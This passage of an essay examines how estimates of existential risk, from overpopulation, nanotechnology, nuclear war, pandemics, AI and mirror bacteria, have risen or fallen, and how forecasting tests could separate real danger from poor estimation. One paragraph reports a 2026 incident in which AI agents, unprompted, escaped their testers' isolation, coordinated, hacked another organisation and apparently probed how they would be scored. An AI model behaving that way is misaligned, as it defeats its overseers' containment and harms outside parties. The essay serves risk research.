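Part of this was a change in the danger itself. Plant breeders, farmers and family-planning programmes helped prevent the crisis, and some of the people involved acted because they feared it. But Ehrlich had written that it was already too late to prevent mass starvation, so his forecast was wrong even if the worry was reasonable. It is harder to say how far the existential risk fell, because the forecasts were about famine and nobody at the time gave a serious probability of extinction.

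The fear of overpopulation faded gradually. At the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford in July 2008, the diplomat Crispin Tickell still listed population growth first among the main pressures on human survival, according to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008). But a journalist who attended wrote in Reason's *The End of Humanity* that overpopulation and famine "paled in comparison" with the other threats discussed.

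### Molecular nanotechnology and the 2008 survey

One of those threats was molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build complex objects atom by atom. In theory, it could produce cheap weapons in enormous numbers, or tiny machines that copy themselves. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed it alongside nuclear war and machine intelligence, and put its deliberate misuse first in a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly be destroyed.

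The participants at Oxford took a similar view. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked them to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100 and reported the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
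| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The participants gave nanotechnology weapons and nuclear wars the same 10% chance of killing a billion people, but thought nanotechnology weapons were five times as likely to cause extinction. They gave AI the same chance of killing a billion people as of causing extinction, so they apparently expected that if it killed a billion people it would kill everyone. Pamlin and Armstrong's list has the same pattern.

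Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, although some of these may have meant zero. Everyone who answered had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

Nanotechnology has since become less prominent in risk estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong put its risk at 0.01% in 2015, 1/500 of the survey's figure for nanotechnology weapons. Ord did not list it separately in 2020, and the published medians of the 2022 tournament include no separate figure for it.

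The estimate fell as progress in molecular nanotechnology remained slow and the people who worry about such risks turned to AI and biotechnology, which were advancing quickly. Nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology is impossible, or built it and found it harmless. The case is the best example of a new danger that once looked enormous and later did not, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake than the size of the fall suggests, because the two figures come from different groups of people using different methods. If the technology arrives late in the century, the earlier estimate may turn out to have been the better one.

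### Artificial intelligence

Estimates of the risk from AI have not fallen as those for nanotechnology did. Experts have estimated how likely AI is to end in disaster in several surveys, though the definition of disaster varied between them.

The earliest large survey after the Oxford conference took place in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that experts gave about a one in three chance that AI able to do most human jobs would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The average probability they gave to "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, was 18%. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

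| Survey | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | Median 5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe after human-level AI | Mean 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | Median 5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 (AI experts) | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | Median 3% |
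| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The median estimate among AI researchers stayed at 5% through seven years in which AI changed enormously. But between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. An estimate that stayed the same through such changes may be a poor measure of the risk. The college graduates surveyed alongside the tournament also gave 5% for extinction from all causes when they answered in percentages. Perhaps many people say 5% when they think something is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

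Estimates depend more on who is asked than on the year. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, noted that three earlier anonymous surveys of other groups had given notably lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of the 2023 question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their average is not evidence that expert estimates had tripled.

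*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. It put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since these models learn from human writing, in which Ord's 10% is a well-known figure, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the human estimates.

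Newer surveys have asked about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters therefore thought harm on this scale slightly more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they had thought extinction far less likely. The two groups disagree most about extinction, the outcome for which there is least evidence.

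### Ord's reassessment in 2024

In 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in risk from pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new figures because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed by that much.

Ord raised his estimate of the nuclear risk entirely because of changes in the world. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and he expected the number of warheads to start rising. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work to reduce nuclear dangers, had also withdrawn from the field.

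Covid-19 was partly a source of knowledge about pandemic risk. It showed that health institutions were weaker than Ord had believed, although vaccines came faster than expected. Governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord was encouraged by better air filtering and by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect unknown germs, but he thought AI would make it easier for people to create dangerous ones.

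Ord's book had concentrated on AI systems that learn to pursue goals by trial and error. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which had learned much about human values from human writing and did not inherently pursue goals of their own. Ord found this somewhat reassuring, though he expected people to turn such models into agents, as developers have since done. He was pleased that governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but alarmed that the largest technology companies were racing one another.

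Ord mostly described changes in the world rather than corrections to first impressions of the risks. The exceptions were climate sensitivity and some lessons from Covid-19. Four years is also a short time to learn that a risk was a hundred times smaller than it seemed.

### How the choice of cases affects the record

The dangers described here are well known because somebody once raised the alarm about them. Dangers that were given high estimates are therefore overrepresented, and high estimates have more room to fall. Even if every first estimate had been reasonable, more estimates in a collection like this would probably have fallen than risen.

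People forget most false alarms, which makes those who raise them seem more reliable than they were. Few now remember how seriously some people took the loss of honeybees, for instance. Wiblin and colleagues cite an estimate that losing every pollinator would reduce the world's crops by only 3–8%. Other false alarms become famous. Sceptics have quoted Ehrlich's predictions for half a century because the predictions were confident, gave dates and failed. A list of such examples would make nearly every warning seem foolish.

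Opponents of the sceptics also have favourite examples, such as the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and about four years later was in charge of the first reactor. His mistake is a good reason not to dismiss a new technology, but he was estimating whether a chain reaction would work rather than how likely it was to destroy humanity.

A successful warning can later look like a false alarm because people responded to it and removed the danger. This may have happened with part of the fear about overpopulation, and it would happen with warnings about the ozone layer if people forgot why governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it.

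The most serious gap is that nobody would be left to record a fatal underestimate. How much this matters depends on how likely humanity was to have been destroyed by now. If the chance was 5%, 19 out of 20 possible histories still have historians, and the missing one can't distort the picture much. If it was 50%, half of the histories are missing, and they are the ones in which somebody was fatally complacent. Anyone who uses the surviving record to argue that the risks were always small is therefore partly assuming what they are trying to prove.

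The gap is narrower for mistakes that people discover by research. Rougier and colleagues did not need an eruption to find that supervolcanoes had been underestimated, and the scientists of 1983 did not need a nuclear war to notice the effects of smoke. Such discoveries can be recorded whether they raise or lower the estimated risk, provided they come before the disaster.

The table below lists the main revisions. Most of them concern one step towards a catastrophe, such as an eruption or a fall in temperature, rather than the probability of extinction, so their sizes cannot be compared directly.

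| Danger and quantity | Earlier and later figures | Direction and size | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids of 1–10 km: chance of impact in the next century | 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000 | Down 20-fold | Knowledge: surveys found 95% of them |
| Supervolcanoes: average gap between eruptions | 45,000–714,000 years to 17,000 years | Frequency up about 3- to 40-fold | Knowledge: allowance for missing eruptions |
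| Nuclear winter: cooling on land, 1983 to early 1990s | About 35°C to 10–20°C | Down by roughly half | Knowledge: better climate models |
| Nuclear winter: duration, 1983 to 2007 | About a year to more than a decade | Up about 10-fold | Knowledge: smoke rises higher and stays longer |
| Nuclear arsenals, 1986 to today | 70,000 warheads to 12,000 | Down about 6-fold | Changed danger: disarmament |
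| Nuclear war: chance of one starting, 2020 to 2024 | No figures | Up, in Ord's judgement | Changed danger: war in Ukraine and failing arms control |
| Climate: expected emissions | Worst pathway possible to between the lowest two | Down, no single figure | Changed danger: lower emissions |
| Climate: chance of sensitivity above 4.5°C | 1 in 6 to about 1 in 10 | Down by about 40% | Knowledge: better understanding of feedbacks |
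| Climate: warming at which some serious harms begin | About 1°C lower than before | Harm up | Knowledge: new evidence on impacts |
| Overpopulation: people in 2100 | 54 billion at the 1968 growth rate to about 10 billion | Down about 5-fold | Both: falling birth rates and a poor forecast |
| Nanotechnology: chance of extinction, 2008 to 2015 | 5% to 0.01% | Down 500-fold | No decisive finding; different estimators |
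| AI: researchers' median, 2016 to 2023 | 5% to 5% | No change | – |

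## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart

Estimates of older risks have both risen and fallen, often because the danger itself changed, so we can't tell from past revisions how much of the pattern comes from growing danger and how much from poor estimation. The table lists five tests that might separate the two, and what each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the pattern.

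| Test | Growth explanation | Estimation explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of first estimates as research proceeds | Rises balance falls on average | Estimates fall on average |
| Natural risks that people noticed late | First estimates are lower than those for new technologies from the start | First estimates are just as high, until people consult the survival record |
| Precursors, or smaller events on the way to a catastrophe | They become more frequent or serious as technology advances | They are rarer or milder than the estimates imply |
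| Forecasting skill | Accurate forecasters give new risks high estimates | Accurate forecasters give new risks low estimates |
| Rare events with known frequencies, and newly identified risks | People judge unfamiliar rare events fairly well, and their estimates for new risks hold up | People greatly overestimate unfamiliar rare events, and their estimates for new risks sink |

People could overestimate a danger that has also grown, so a result in one column doesn't rule out the other.

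### Whether first estimates drift downward

If first estimates are unbiased, later changes to them should average zero, but if they are too high, they should fall on average as researchers learn more. This test has to leave out decreases that happened because people made the world safer, such as the part of the fall in climate risk that Ord credited to lower emissions.

The simplest version of the test counts how many first estimates later fell. Suppose 50% should fall under one view and 90% under the other. Each fall then multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% view by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each rise multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Six falls in eight favour the 90% view by only about 1.4 to 1 (1.8^6 × 0.2^2). Seven falls favour it by 12 to 1 and eight by 110 to 1, so reclassifying a single case changes the odds ninefold.

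Six of the past revisions to older risks came mainly from better knowledge; three lowered the estimate and three raised it. That would favour the 50% view by about 21 to 1, but the six are not independent, and most concern one step towards a catastrophe rather than the chance of extinction.

Even an unbroken run of falling risk estimates would be weak evidence of bias. In Garfinkel's *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a calibrated person starts by giving each plausible new danger a 10% chance of being major, and 90% of those estimates later fall. If a biased person gave the same 10% to dangers of which only 1% are major, 99% of the estimates would fall. Eight falls out of eight would therefore favour bias over calibration by only about 2 to 1, or (0.99/0.9)^8.

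It would take 32 falls in estimated risk, with no rises, to favour bias over calibration by 20 to 1. A single danger that turned out to be major would then cancel the evidence from about 24 of those falls, because such a discovery is ten times as likely if the person is calibrated. A calibrated person expects many small falls and a few very large rises, so each fall is only weak evidence of bias, and the size of the changes matters as well as their direction.

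#### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether people update their probabilities correctly. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is that probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. If someone updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

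Garfinkel's example shows why. An estimate of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and learning the truth removes all of it. The estimate has a 90% chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.1^2, or 0.01, and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, a movement of 0.9^2, or 0.81. The average movement is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, which is also 0.09.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, so on average they changed their minds too much. Prices in a large sports betting market nearly passed the test.

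Inflated estimates of existential risk would produce the opposite result, too little movement relative to the fall in uncertainty. If ten estimates of 10% all fell to zero, the total movement would be 0.1 and the total fall in uncertainty 0.9. But ten calibrated estimates of 10% would also all fall to zero 35% of the time, so it would take more cases to show that the estimates were inflated.

As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3. For questions that eventually get a definite answer, they suggest checking instead that the starting uncertainties add up to at least 3. Reaching that total would take 34 dangers estimated at 10% each, or about 3,000 estimated at 1 in 1,000 each. The uncertainties of the eleven figures in Ord's table add up to only 0.18.

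The test is also designed to detect a different bias, a tendency to move back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one answer, the bias at issue here. Random errors in the reported probabilities add movement, so they could hide the shortage of movement that inflated estimates would cause. Averaging the rises and falls would be simpler, but it would need many cases too.

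A steady decline may also occur when the estimates are correct. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. A sensible observer would slightly raise their estimate of his chance of winning after each day without a gaffe, until the election or a gaffe. A correct estimate of the danger from a technology could likewise fall a little in every safe year and jump only if something went badly wrong.

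Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Early arguments about a new danger are often weak evidence, so people may raise their estimates too far when they hear them. But people would also overreact to weak arguments for safety, so the finding supports an upward bias only if alarming arguments tend to come first or get more attention.

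### Natural risks as a control group

Natural risks that people noticed late, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, can serve as a control group because technology did not make them more dangerous while scientists were discovering the threat. If people's first estimates of these risks were as high as today's estimates for AI, growing danger could not explain those early estimates.

Today's low estimates for natural risks such as asteroids are little evidence against the estimation explanation, because humanity's survival record would have lowered the estimates even if they had started high. Suppose someone in 1980 thought it equally likely that asteroids carried a 10% risk of extinction per century or a risk of 1 in a million. Their initial estimate would be about 5%. If the risk were really 10%, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be less than 1 in 10^91, so taking the survival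 record into account would reduce their estimate to almost exactly 1 in a million. The result would be the same if they had started out 99% sure of the higher risk.

We can learn people's first impressions of a risk only from estimates they made before consulting the record of past events, and such estimates are hard to find. Scientists usually discover a natural hazard through traces of past events, such as craters or layers of ash, so they tend to get evidence of its frequency at the same time. Chapman and Morrison's 1994 figure for asteroid impacts, for example, was already based on impact rates. Ord's remark that asteroids first seem a very plausible way to go extinct describes how someone might reason, not an estimate that anyone actually made.

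An experiment could supply the missing data. Researchers could describe several dangers, some natural and some technological, to people who know little about any of them. The descriptions would explain in equal detail how each danger might kill everyone, without mentioning how long it had existed. Participants would estimate a probability for each danger, then learn its age and estimate again.

If participants first rated the natural dangers as high as the technological ones, and lowered those ratings only after learning how old the natural dangers are, that would support the estimation explanation. If they rated the natural dangers much lower from the start, they would apparently have some other reason for rating technology as more dangerous. However, participants would already know that humanity has survived so far, and some would use that fact without being told to. Researchers could avoid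 part of this problem by asking about settlers who have just arrived on another planet.

This experiment would measure how badly people misjudge dangers they don't understand. It could not show that specialists misjudge AI by the same amount, because they have studied the arguments and many have worked with the systems.

### Precursors

A precursor completes some but not all of the steps towards a catastrophe. It is more direct evidence about the danger than first impressions, which mainly reflect the people who form them. Its relevance to existential risk depends on how many steps remain and how difficult they are.

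#### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear war has the best-documented precursors. Besides the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Petrov incident, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack in 1979 because a training scenario had got into the live system. In 1995 Russian officers briefly suspected that a Norwegian research rocket was a missile.

None of these incidents led to war, which limits how dangerous a typical one could have been. Suppose there have been ten comparable near misses. If each had the 80% chance of ending in war that Dickens gave the Petrov incident, the chance of escaping all ten would be about 1 in 10 million. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of escaping all ten would be 35%. An average chance above about 26% would make ten escapes less than 5% likely. The Petrov incident may have been much more dangerous than the average, but all ten can't have been that dangerous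 unless the world was extraordinarily lucky.

Near misses are good evidence that people have built something that could accidentally kill hundreds of millions. They provide no information about whether survivors could rebuild, and much of the disagreement over nuclear extinction risk is about whether they could.

#### Laboratory escapes

In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from about 1950 that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

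These cases support one part of the growth explanation, because germs escape even from laboratories designed to contain them, and this risk didn't exist before modern laboratories. But the accidents came nowhere near threatening humanity's survival, and they involved germs that had evolved naturally. Ord rates engineered pandemics as more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because he thinks an engineered germ could be much worse. Past escapes provide little evidence of how much worse it could be, or of how often somebody would release one on purpose.

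#### AI assistance with biology

Researchers can measure how much AI helps with biological work by giving the same task to two groups, one with an AI model and the other with only the usual sources. Results have varied with the task and the model. Some trials found little benefit in laboratory work, while others found a clear benefit in planning.

Such trials test the claim that technology lets more people cause great harm. Suppose AI doubled the share of beginners who could complete the hardest step in making a dangerous germ, and all of them could already complete the other steps. The number of capable people would double, and so would the chance of an attack, as long as that chance was small. If nearly all of them still failed at some other step, the effect would be much smaller. A trial of one step therefore can't show how much the overall risk rises, and a trial of every step would be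 dangerous.

#### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, without being asked to, a large group of AI agents got around the isolation their testers had imposed, exchanged messages and broke into another organisation's computers. They appeared to be trying to find out how the testers would score them.

The incident is stronger evidence than an argument that such behaviour is possible. It combined several things that people worried about AI had predicted, including unwanted goals, coordination between systems and a failure of containment. But an AI takeover would also require the systems to gain resources, overcome organised human resistance and survive attempts to switch them off. The break-in did not test most of those abilities.

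Sceptics in one Forecasting Research Institute study had already said how much evidence of this kind would change their minds. They gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of existential risk from AI from 0.1% to 1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described their answers in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

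A tenfold increase is a large response to one finding, but 1% is still only a tenth of Ord's estimate. The sceptics evidently thought most of the difficulty lay in the later steps. If the finding did not come, they would have to lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09% to be consistent, because they hardly expected it.

A lack of medium-sized AI disasters would be only limited reassurance. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave AI the same chance of killing a billion people as of killing everyone. If they were right that an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone, there may be few medium-sized disasters to serve as a warning. Engineered germs could cause outbreaks of any size, so many years without a serious one would be more informative.

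### Forecasters' records

If the people who predict the near future best also gave the lowest estimates for new risks, this would be evidence that the high estimates are inflated. Researchers can check this using the 2022 forecasting tournament, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those answers.

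Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| AI test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
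| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because general progress in language models probably caused all four surprises. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

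For climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

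The specialists therefore expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

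Participants' accuracy did not correlate with their estimates of long-run risk. But 38 questions could easily be too few to detect a real link, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so the lack of correlation is not evidence that the two explanations are equally good.

The AI results count against one version of the estimation explanation, in which people are too impressed by every new technology. Even the specialists, on average, gave the observed progress only a one in four chance. However, people who underestimate how quickly AI will advance in mathematics could still overestimate the chance that it destroys humanity, because that also depends on whether people keep control of it.

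Later forecasting questions may be more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of AI forecasts from 2021 to 2023 in which both experts and superforecasters initially underestimated progress. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The paper recommends frequent tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away to find out which kinds of forecaster and which early signs best predict later developments.

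The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Other questions cover the use of nuclear weapons and disease emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030.

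### An attempt to settle the dispute over AI

The institute also looked for short-term evidence that would bring opposing views on AI risk together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, so they were not a typical sample of AI researchers.

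The participants had eight weeks to read, debate and make forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments in the project had not caused the changes in their estimates.

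Researchers often fail to agree even in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating researchers described a change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. They expected one of the best cruxes to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. If each question closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about 14 to halve the disagreement. The concerned participants found questions about progress in making AI safe useful, while the sceptics favoured questions about lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's short-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group.

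The sceptics gave a low estimate for this century, but they still thought AI could cause a disaster. They gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88%. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of disasters that included a major fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

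This is a problem for the most extreme form of the estimation explanation, which holds that all existential risks are tiny. The two groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI might cause a disaster and how likely the worst outcomes were. They also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff's estimates also varied enormously with the choice between such comparisons.

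One reader of the results suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain than someone who expects things to continue. Another replied that this was probably true but did not solve the group's problem, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome that general reason for doubt. Both points are reasonable, but the accuracy results weaken the appeal to forecasting records, because the superforecasters were no better than the specialists overall and were further off about AI.

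### Rare events with known frequencies

Researchers could test how well people judge small probabilities without waiting until 2100. They could ask the people who estimated existential risks about rare events whose frequencies are known but unfamiliar, such as particular industrial accidents, diseases or volcanic eruptions, and compare the answers with the records. The estimation explanation would gain support if people overestimated the least familiar events most, especially if those who gave high estimates for AI overestimated by the largest factors.

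The institute has not solved this problem for its own surveys. Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. Asking each question in both percentages and odds would help separate forecasters' real beliefs from the effects of the response scale.

Known answers also make it possible to correct later estimates. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people classified images. The researchers adjusted people's probabilities with a linear formula on the log-odds scale. They could fit its two parameters only because they already knew the correct labels for a set of images.

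Such a correction could be very large. Suppose a trial found that people's 50% estimates are accurate, but that events they rate at 5% actually happen 1 time in 10,000. The base-10 log odds of 5% and 1 in 10,000 are about −1.28 and −4, so the correction multiplies log odds by about 3.1. An estimate of 10%, which has log odds of −0.95, would then become about −3, or 1 in 1,000.

A result like that would seriously challenge published estimates of AI risk, but the correction should apply only to people who make the same kind of error about AI as about the events in the trial. Someone who misjudges volcanoes because they know little about them may know a lot about AI. A trial would be most convincing if it tested the people who made the estimates in the published lists and included rare technological failures from fields close to their own.

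Some forecasts of rare events can be tested on AI models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used small sets of 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict how often a model would be likely to produce certain unwanted information in a much larger set. The predictions were close even when no question in the small set was likely to produce it. But the paper notes that the absolute errors had to be small, because both the predictions and the true frequencies were below one divided by the number of questions in the small set. For existential risk, it matters more whether an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. Humanity also cannot repeat its encounter with advanced AI the way a model can answer a test question thousands of times.

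### Registering estimates for new risks

The best data on first estimates would come from recording them when somebody identifies a new risk, then tracking the same people's estimates as research proceeds. This would avoid choosing cases in hindsight. Karger compares the idea to surveys that have collected professional economists' forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. *Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly proposes new tournaments that would reward short-term accuracy while developing better ways to advance long-term debates.

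The register should include dangers that people dismiss as well as those that alarm them. Otherwise it would contain mainly high estimates, which are more likely to be overestimates even if people's errors are symmetrical.

Scoring the estimates too early could cause a different error. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Scoring the forecasts while some deadlines were still ahead made the forecaster's probabilities look too low. This happens because an event can be scored as soon as it occurs, but a non-event can be scored only after its deadline, so events that occurred are overrepresented in the early scores.

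Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and 25 happen in the first five. Someone who scored only the settled questions would count 25 out of 25 and conclude that 50% was far too low. The proper method is to wait for the deadline, or to compare the 25 events with the number the forecaster expected by then. With existential risks, it is also easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the estimates were too high, because every registered danger will look like a false alarm until a disaster occurs.

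#### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be a good first entry in such a register. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it.

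CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists publicly warned about the danger of mirror life in December 2024. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The title quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agreed. Even so, Ireland writes that preventing the creation of mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, partly because mirror molecules could be useful in medicine.

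*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban mirror life research or restrict it heavily. *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (Kommersant, 2026) covered an appeal in October against creating mirror bacteria. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror life.

These responses could reduce the danger without showing that the first estimates were wrong. A register should therefore record separately the chance that somebody creates mirror bacteria and the chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. Suppose someone puts these at 20% and 5%, for an overall risk of 1%. If a ban reduces the chance of creation to 2%, the overall risk falls to 0.1%, but the 5% stays the same. Only a change in the 5% that came from better knowledge would be evidence of how good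 the first estimate was.

The register should also include improvements in detection, recorded as changes in protection. If doctors could find an outbreak early enough to contain it, the chance that creating the bacteria would lead to catastrophe would fall, even if the bacteria were as dangerous as feared. The estimators could record the estimate they would have given without the new detection method.

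Researchers can study some parts of the danger without creating a mirror organism. For example, they can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules and work out which nutrients a mirror bacterium could use. Estimates of the risk should fall sharply if the bacterium could not find enough food outside a laboratory, and rise if it could grow easily and immune cells ignored it. Before the results come in, the scientists who warned of the danger could state how much each one would change their estimates.
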